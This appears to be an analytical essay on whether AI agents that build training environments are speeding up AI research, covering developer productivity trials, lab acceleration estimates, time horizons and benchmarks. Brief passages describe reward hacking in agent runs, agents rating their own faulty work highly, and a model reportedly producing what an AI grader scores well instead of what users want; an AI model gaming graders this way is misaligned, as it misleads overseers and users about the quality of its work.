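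Ordinary software companies have the same problem. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes Fiona Chen and James Stratton's Harvard study of more than 700 companies. After companies introduced agents, the amount of code rose by 30%, but the rate at which teams completed planned tasks and features didn't change significantly. The wait between submitting a change and merging it grew by 49%, and reviewers asked for revisions almost twice as often.

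Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimated how well AI effort can stand in for human effort in making software. They got an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In the standard formula, with the two kinds of effort starting out equally important,

output = (½ × AI effort⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

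Doubling AI effort while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. I gave the two equal starting weights for simplicity, but an elasticity this low limits the gain from AI effort whatever the weights.

AI researchers may keep more of the gain than these companies do, because a script for a single experiment only has to work once, while a product has to be good enough for customers. Training environments are probably more like products, because they need careful checking.

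### Developers' guesses and METR's trials

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. The best-known evidence is METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The trial covered 246 tasks, according to Domenic, one of the participants. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers thought AI had made them faster (Bowley 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

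The slowdown applies to tools from early 2025, so it is now out of date. The mistake in perception is still relevant because Anthropic's poll relies on the same kind of guess.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, give these results:

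| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals in the second trial are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than measured, and the data are only very weak evidence of its size, because AI had become too popular for the experiment to work. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without it. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

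A few missing tasks can change a trial's result a lot. A developer might have nine two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 10% and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. Across all ten, AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken. The first trial may have had a milder version of the same bias. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he hadn't submitted tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI.

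One alternative METR considered was giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

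Nobody had to work without AI, so this design avoids the refusals. But it measures the advantage of one model over another, not the total benefit of AI, and it uses a task with an exact score. Many environments have no such score to show the person or the agent whether the latest change helped.

In a survey from May 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

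### OpenAI's models in their own development

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) describes the model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's researchers used early versions to monitor and debug the training run, look for patterns in the model's behaviour and suggest fixes. Its engineers used Codex to improve the program around the model and find bugs that affected users. In one case, the model wrote simple text-matching rules to measure how often users were satisfied or had to clarify a request, ran them over all the logs from an early test and reported its conclusions.

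An early version of GPT-5.3-Codex helped to train the finished model, which is a small feedback loop within a single generation. But people were in charge of the work, and none of OpenAI's examples involves building a training environment. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) calls the claim in some headlines that "Codex built itself" an overstatement, since other software companies already use AI for similar work.

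OpenAI has since published success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates depend heavily on the kind of work. Agents' success rate on tasks was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code to run models for users. Building environments is mostly programming, so the high rate for monitoring is a poor guide to how well agents would build them.

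OpenAI's researchers also used agents heavily. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. For each researcher in the top tenth, it would have cost at least $23,000 a day. List prices are roughly what outsiders would pay, not what the usage cost OpenAI, and heavy use doesn't prove that the work was valuable.

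OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If researchers value 60 people with agents as much as 100 without, they think each person with agents is worth about 1.7 without. That is still a guess, but it's much lower than the figure of 4 times in Anthropic's poll. One reason may be that researchers asked about giving up colleagues also consider what those colleagues do besides writing code.

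### Has AI progress itself sped up?

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it did find that some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved.

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news summary, gives the main figures. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code. Developers fully delegated only 11.9% of proposed changes to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April, so about 88% still needed a person to steer or contribute. Both figures can be true because an agent can write every line of a change while a person directs it. According to Google's report, which drew on a survey of 12 senior staff, people remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments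 and working out why training had gone wrong.

DeepMind also tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only about half a year of data after that date, a real 30% speed-up could easily fail to reach significance, so the result is stronger evidence against a dramatic acceleration than against a modest one. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and compute.

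At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Much of this is compatible with the October report, although it sounds like a reversal. If each advance is harder than the last, agents could be doing a lot of the work needed to keep progress steady without accelerating it. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, Kavukcuoglu also credited decisions made six or seven months earlier and insisted that there had been no sudden change.

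He also had newer evidence. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, after the report came out, according to unwire.hk's account of the interview, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026).

The two statements are harder to reconcile on Argon. In its safety report, DeepMind attributed Argon's high score to investment and compute, but Kavukcuoglu included Argon among the models that had benefited from self-improvement. I would put more weight on the report because he gave no figure for the size of the effect, and he headed a laboratory that wanted to show it had caught up with its rivals. However, DeepMind also had a reason to understate any acceleration in a safety report, since evidence of rapid acceleration would have made Argon look more dangerous.

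The strongest evidence for a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index, the rate was 1.9 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

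METR was confident that faster growth in compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. By simple arithmetic, that is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

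The estimate could still be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving faster at these than at other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Zvi points out in his commentary on the findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the data from publicly released models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation much less convincing.

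Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. But METR saw that evidence and could publish its main conclusions freely, which makes its estimate more credible than a staff poll.

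DeepMind's 30% is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The two companies may really differ, since Anthropic may have adopted agents earlier or given them more of the work. But they also use different indexes and starting dates, so the gap between 1.3 and 1.9 doesn't show which company uses agents better.

### How many environments do agents build?

Even a reliable figure for Anthropic's acceleration wouldn't show how much of it came from training environments. Agents could have sped up progress by writing faster training code or running more experiments. Anthropic's June figures don't separate environments from other code, nor do OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex or the published figures from DeepMind's report. Greenblatt, an outsider, says AI companies put huge amounts of AI labour into environments, but doesn't estimate the share.

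StepFun and DeepSeek publish how many environments their agents built. To calculate the agents' share, one would also need to know how many environments each company used in total and how much of the work on each environment was done by humans.

The share of code that agents write doesn't measure how many environments they build on their own. Suppose a company builds 100 environments, and agents write 80% of the code in each while people write every grader. Agents have then written most of the code but built no environment on their own. The graders matter far more to the feedback loop than the number of lines, because they determine what the next model learns.

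Counting whole environments can mislead too. Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 bug-fixing tasks that agents built and 5,000 office tasks that experts built. Agents built 91% of the tasks, but if the model practises on each expert task ten times as often, only half of its attempts take place in environments that agents built. If the office tasks also take longer, those environments account for less than half of the training compute.

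Companies have a commercial reason to keep these numbers private, since a breakdown of training environments would show rivals which skills they are working on. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a company that benefits if data is scarce, responded to Anthropic's June figures by pointing to "data and compute bottlenecks". Anthropic could test his claim without revealing any skills by publishing how many hours of human work go into each environment it accepts for training. If agents are taking over the work of building environments, that number should be falling even as the tasks get harder.

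## What do benchmark scores show about agents' ability to build environments?

Without companies' own counts, benchmark scores are the best clues to what agents could build. Agents score very well on programming and are improving quickly, but they do much worse on the few benchmarks that include choosing a task or designing a way to grade one.

In September 2025, Greenblatt guessed that engineers need a few days to make a high-quality new class of environments, and he put three question marks after the guess. He estimated that an agent would need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% reliability to do the same job mostly alone, with people only suggesting what to build. An agent with a 24-hour horizon can complete tasks that take a person three ordinary working days, with an 80% success rate. He expected agents to reach this level in about three years, around September 2028.

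### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon describes how hard a task an agent can complete, not how long the agent runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. For most tasks, it pays skilled people to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times, and human reviewers check any runs that look like reward hacking. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

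The 80% horizon is much shorter because the curve falls gradually. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to METR's results as posted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The curve has the form

odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)ᵇ

where the odds are the number of successes per failure. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, so GPT-5's two horizons give b a value of about 0.81. Each halving of the task length then multiplies the odds by about 1.8, and it takes two and a half halvings to get from 50% to 80%.

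| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 24 hours | 13% |

These predictions average over very different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Skill at building environments could be just as uneven. An agent with a long average horizon might reliably build database applications but never manage to build a realistic simulated law firm.

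### How close are agents to Greenblatt's threshold?

In May 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the same model's 80% horizon at 4 hours.

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with harder tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

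Astra's horizon of a working week is presumably a 50% horizon, which METR usually reports first. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon, and Mythos Preview's was at least four times. If similar ratios hold for Astra, 40 hours at 50% would be roughly 7 to 10 hours at 80%. Naam compares real work with horizons predicted from general capability scores, and his ratios imply 6 to 9 hours.

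The best agents are therefore about a third of the way to 24 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, they would get there in spring 2027, almost a year and a half before Greenblatt expected. For his forecast to hold, the time had to double almost six times from GPT-5's 25 minutes, or once every six months, and progress has been faster.

The estimate is uncertain because METR's older tasks had become too easy. METR can find a model's limit only with tasks the model fails, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a range equal to nearly ten months of progress at the current rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, it runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

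Choices in the analysis matter less. Correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about one month of progress (METR, 2026).

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the same 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid earlier growth in horizons was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. GPT-5's 80% horizon was already near the top of that range, so this doesn't explain the growth since then.

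A bigger problem is that Greenblatt and METR may be measuring different people's time. METR's testers are skilled professionals, but they are new to each project. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the field could be up to ten times faster. If Greenblatt's few days refer to experienced environment builders, the threshold on METR's scale could be as high as 240 hours. Reaching that would take another 3.3 doublings, or about a year, which would move the date to spring 2028, close to Greenblatt's original forecast.

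The 80% requirement also depends on whether a developer can spot the failures. StepFun's agents failed in 60% of their attempts to build repository environments but still produced 50,000 environments, because running the tests before and after the fix exposes most failures. With a check like that, an agent that succeeds half the time would have an 87.5% chance of producing at least one good environment in three tries. But if the developer can't tell a faulty grader from a sound one, trying again doesn't help, and 80% reliability would leave one in five classes of environments faulty.

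### Tests of research skill

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks Claude to make it run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. The new version must still pass the original correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

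The models can be compared fairly because the test stayed the same, but the size of the result depends on how slow the starting code was. METR ran a similar test on code that people had already spent nearly two years improving. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model in the shortest time, and since May 2024 they have cut it from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six AI models tried to beat the March 2026 record, each with up to $10,000 to spend on computing and running the agent. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

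METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that fail, so $10,000 would buy about 4%. The "expenditure horizon" is METR's term for the spending level at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement, and the highest it found was $3,300. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project, but found many of them unoriginal. Newer models may do better.

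Building an environment involves both kinds of work. Making a slow simulator faster is like Anthropic's test, and agents do this kind of work very well. Writing a coding task that teaches a model something new, when the developer already has 50,000 tasks, is more like the speedrun.

Agents did better on an open research problem that came with a clear score. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents look for ways to have a weak model supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance (0%) and that of a strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed and ran every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring method. The result also didn't carry over cleanly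 to full-sized models.

Anthropic has also tested whether models can choose the next step in a research session. It found 129 moments when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but could be small.

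Anthropic had picked these moments because the researchers made mistakes at them, which favoured the models. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Given these two rates, a model would do better than the researcher overall only if the researcher went wrong at more than two-thirds of all decision points.

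### How much lower are scores on real work?

Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the group's standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

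On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a bad sign for environment building, because an agent that overrates its own work will approve its own faulty graders. But agents needn't meet an employee's high standard to build environments that a small model can learn from.

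FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change to a program by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1%. This score could understate agents' ability to build environments, because a maintainer may reject badly written code that works and could run a sound training environment.

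OpenAI's internal figures are the most direct evidence. Its agents succeeded at 29% of tasks that involved creating environments for training or evaluating models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a summary by the Russian technology site iXBT. That is close to the lowest success rate for any type of task. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

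The 29% counts only work that agents finished without help, so they may have helped with some of the other 71%. OpenAI warns that its rates depend on which tasks researchers give the agents, and researchers may give them harder environments to build as they improve. Still, the figure is better evidence than any coding benchmark because it comes from jobs that researchers wanted done.

Agents' time horizons on real work look very short at 80% reliability. Naam calculates about 16 minutes for OpenAI's own tasks, after adjusting upwards for unclear requests and broken tools, and 9 minutes for Google's. Greenblatt's 24 hours is 90 times the OpenAI figure. Naam also argues that these horizons are growing far more slowly than METR's.

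That depends on the success rate. OpenAI's results for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, which range from 13% to 46%, allow a rough comparison between March and October. Taking 3 and 6 hours as the typical lengths and fitting METR's kind of curve to each month gives:

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 17 minutes |
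| 25% | just under 3 hours | about 12 hours |

The 80% row is far outside the data, although its October value is close to Naam's. If the pattern is right, agents have become much more likely to finish long jobs but only slightly more reliable on short ones. That would help developers far more if they can recognise and discard failed environments.

### What coding benchmarks leave out

A coding benchmark supplies the task and the grader, but an agent that builds an environment has to produce both. To build a task from the leap-day bug, an agent must notice that the bug report allows two reasonable dates, then either specify one in the instructions or accept both in the tests. An agent taking the benchmark only has to fix the code, and it could solve every problem without having to notice such an ambiguity.

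Benchmarks leave this out partly because they need automatic scoring. METR acknowledges that automatic scoring makes its tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. Witkin centres his criticism on this limitation in *Against the METR graph*. METR has also found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program does the scoring. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that automatic graders can also be faulty.

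Mistakes in a grader also take longer to show up than bugs in a program, which tests catch within minutes. If an agent writes a grader that rewards the wrong thing, training may run for weeks without an error message for the agent to learn from, and the only sign of the mistake is the trained model's bad behavior.

An agent's own training may even have taught it to satisfy graders instead of users. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is an impression from early use, not a measurement, but an agent with this habit could write environments that look excellent to a reviewing model and teach its successor very little.

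METR's November update included two tests of these missing skills, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The first test is very close to building a training environment, because evaluations and environments both need well-chosen tasks and a sound way to score them. It is harder in one respect, because an evaluation is useful to METR only if it measures something METR's specialists can't already measure well, whereas a good training task only has to give a model worthwhile practice. The second test resembles grading an essay or a legal memo, where a judging model has no exact answer to rely on.

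### What a direct benchmark would measure

Existing tests of environment building cover parts of the job. EnvAgent's benchmark, for example, checks whether a container runs and has the right tools, but includes no grader. A fuller test would give every agent the same brief, source material and budget. The brief might be to teach a model to match invoices with bank payments. The agent would decide which situations to include, build the software and write the graders. Evaluators could then measure four things:

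- **Grader errors.** They would run each grader on a hidden set of solutions that experts had already judged. Some would be correct but unusual, some subtly wrong and some attempts to cheat. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections need separate scores because they do different damage.
- **Difficulty.** A model stronger than the builder would attempt the tasks, to show how many could still teach a successor something.
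- **Learning.** Identical copies of one model would train on each builder's environments, with equal compute, and then take tests that people had written.
- **Human repair.** Experts would record how many hours of work each set of environments needed before they would accept it.

Experienced engineers should get the same brief and budget as the agents, because a score for grader errors means little without knowing how many errors people make. Evaluators could test the choice of task separately by replacing the brief with a record of a model's failures and letting each builder decide what the model should practise. Chen and colleagues' experiment with routes on a grid did this on a tiny scale, where the builder had 24 numbers to choose.

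The training makes such a benchmark expensive. At 100,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts at each of 500 tasks would cost $48,000. Doing three runs to average out noise would cost $144,000 for each builder tested. A small open-weight model would be far cheaper to train, but it could learn from environments that are much too easy to help train the builder's successor.

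## How much would a closed loop speed up AI progress, and in which fields?

If agents built environments faster but no better, AI research would probably speed up by less than half, because developers would still have to do everything else. A larger speed-up would need better environments, or environments that make agents better at the rest of AI research. The gains would come first in fields where a program can check the work, but there is little direct evidence on how far they would spread to other fields.

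### The limit set by the rest of the work

One reader of Greenblatt's September 2025 post guessed that data and environments make up about a third of AI research. If agents do that third 10 times faster, work that used to take a year takes

2/3 + (1/3 ÷ 10) = 0.7 years

so research goes 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. Even if agents built environments instantly, the other work would still take two-thirds of a year, so research could never go more than 1.5 times as fast.

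| Share of research that agents speed up | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| One-third | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.50 |
| One-half | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |

The share is one person's guess, and as agents get faster, it soon matters more than their speed. With a share of one-third, going from agents that are 10 times as fast to instant ones adds only 0.07 to the overall speedup. Keeping agents at 10 times as fast and raising the share to one-half adds about 0.4.

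People also change what they do when part of their work gets faster, which this formula leaves out. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, considered a strict case in which each piece of code is useful only with a fixed amount of other work. If researchers used to spend half their time on that other work, faster coding could at most double their code output. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they did in 2024. In the strict case, that would be possible only if coding had once taken up at least seven-eighths of their time, so they are probably writing a lot of code they would once have skipped. If environments became easier to build, developers could likewise build many more of them and get less from each.

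### Better environments, and the compute to train on them

The limit of 1.5 doesn't apply to improvements in task quality. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with bug-fixing tasks, a model gained more than twice as much from audited tasks as from the same number of original ones. If agents could improve a developer's tasks that much, the same training run would achieve far more.

Gains in quality can also carry over into the next round. Even with a loop gain of 0.25, a crude estimate from Chen and colleagues' grids, any improvement from outside the loop would eventually grow by about a third.

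However, training on more environments takes more compute. At Mechanize's lower and higher figures of $480 and $2,400 per task, training on another million tasks would cost between $480 million and $2.4 billion. A company whose agents produced ten times as many tasks probably couldn't afford to train on them all, so it would benefit mainly from picking the best ones.

### Are better environments already part of the trend?

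Greenblatt expected better environments to drive a lot of progress without making it faster than before. Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points a year, and better environments account for 3 of those points. If environments keep improving at the same rate, the score keeps rising by 10 points a year. If they stopped improving, it would rise by 7. Progress speeds up only if environments contribute more each year than they do now. If they added 6 points instead of 3, the score would rise by 13 points a year.

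He thinks steady trends in AI usually consist of many advances that each seem enormous to the people working on them. He counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: training neural networks at a substantial scale, starting with AlexNet, and scaling up pre-training, starting with OpenAI's first GPT model. He also pointed out that when a company puts more staff and money into environments, it takes them away from other work that was probably almost as useful.

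Readers raised several objections. One agreed with his conclusion but thought he relied too heavily on METR's time horizons, because they were noisy and covered only about two years of rapid growth. Another expected models' ability to use computers to leap suddenly once someone assembled enough tasks, such as 150,000 video games with a record of whether the model won each one. Such a leap could happen in a field where the lack of environments is the main obstacle, even if average progress across all fields barely changed.

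Progress has also sped up before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of benchmarks began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Greenblatt had called the effect of RL only somewhat above trend. These results suggest it was larger, although they don't separate the effect of the environments from that of the new training methods and the extra compute.

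Greenblatt also seems to have underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research in 2026. He expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Zvi, whereas METR's best estimate for Anthropic was about twice the earlier rate of progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own research.

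METR's central estimate implies that AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If environments are a third of the work, building them faster could make progress at most 1.5 times as fast, so agents must also have improved the environments or sped up other research. At the bottom of METR's range, faster building would be enough to explain the whole speedup.

### Does human expert data drive progress?

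Greenblatt expects a much larger speed-up once AI can do all of AI research. In Dwarkesh Patel's August 2026 interview, *Ryan Greenblatt*, he put full automation at around 2030 or 2031 and guessed that it would produce four or five years of progress in one year. Patel doubted this because he thought human experts were behind most recent progress. An industry worth tens of billions of dollars has recorded these experts' judgement in environments and worked examples, and an automated research lab would have to replace that judgement.

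Patel claimed that improving GPT-3.5's coding would have been very difficult without any human experts. Greenblatt replied that it wouldn't have made a huge difference if companies had gone without the last two doublings of expert data. Both could be right, because a company without those two doublings would still have had a quarter of the data.

Companies spend 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data, but Patel thinks that's partly because compute is easier to scale up. As his comparison with oil suggests, the ratio doesn't measure how much worse their models would be without the data.

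Free data would save AI companies little compared with what they spend on compute. A company that spends $10 on compute for every $1 on data could buy 10% more compute with the savings. Greenblatt has estimated that a fourfold increase in effective compute is worth about half a year of progress, which would make 10% more compute worth about 12 days. If the company spent $20 on compute for every $1 on data, the savings would be worth about six days. Free environments would therefore have to be better, more numerous or more varied than the ones companies buy today to speed up progress noticeably.

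Greenblatt proposed a test that would address the disagreement more directly. Mythos 5 would build two complete late-stage training programmes, both with access to internet data. One would use the best current methods and very few human experts, and the other would use 2024 methods and many experts. He expects the current methods to do quite well. He admitted that the test is messy, partly because it isn't clear which model Mythos should train or whether it could produce one better than itself.

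### How much progress comes from data?

Forecasters often divide AI progress into more compute and better algorithms, and count better data as part of the algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer for this reason. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that most of this progress comes from better data. His example is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as the much older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to larger datasets that more closely match the tasks models are tested on. He bases this on experience in the field and says he has no detailed evidence.

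Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, tested the idea for pre-training in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one openly published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale tested, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

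That result supports Patel's view that data matters, but it provides little evidence about the value of experts. The data improved because people collected more of the web and filtered it better, and almost none of the improvement came from paying specialists to write text. Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could make such improvements themselves by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. The experiment also probably understates the value of better recipes, since many of them were designed to keep very large training runs from failing. Large models may also benefit less from careful filtering, because they have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

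Pre-training is only part of the story, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was discussing whether companies could limit dangerous progress by agreeing limits on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

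| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was much better than GPT-4o at predicting text and scored 10 points higher. o3 was hardly any better at predicting text but scored 22 points higher. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were nearly equal at predicting text but scored 130 and 140.

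Post-training can produce large gains, so improving it is a plausible way to speed up AI progress. But the scores don't show how much the environments contributed, because OpenAI also improved its RL methods, used more compute for RL, and let o1 and o3 reason at length before answering.

### Would compute run out first?

Although a company can copy an improved agent thousands of times, it can't copy its data centres. The research group Forethought asks whether better algorithms alone could cause a rapid takeoff if the world's total compute stayed the same. Its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls such a takeoff a software-only intelligence explosion.

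Greenblatt's forecast requires something close to that. He puts GPT-3's training at about 3 × 10²³ operations and Mythos's at slightly more than 1,000 times as many. He thinks a developer with only GPT-3's compute could now use better algorithms and data to train a model somewhat better than GPT-4. He estimates that making five years of overall progress with little new compute would take about eight years' worth of improvements in algorithms and data.

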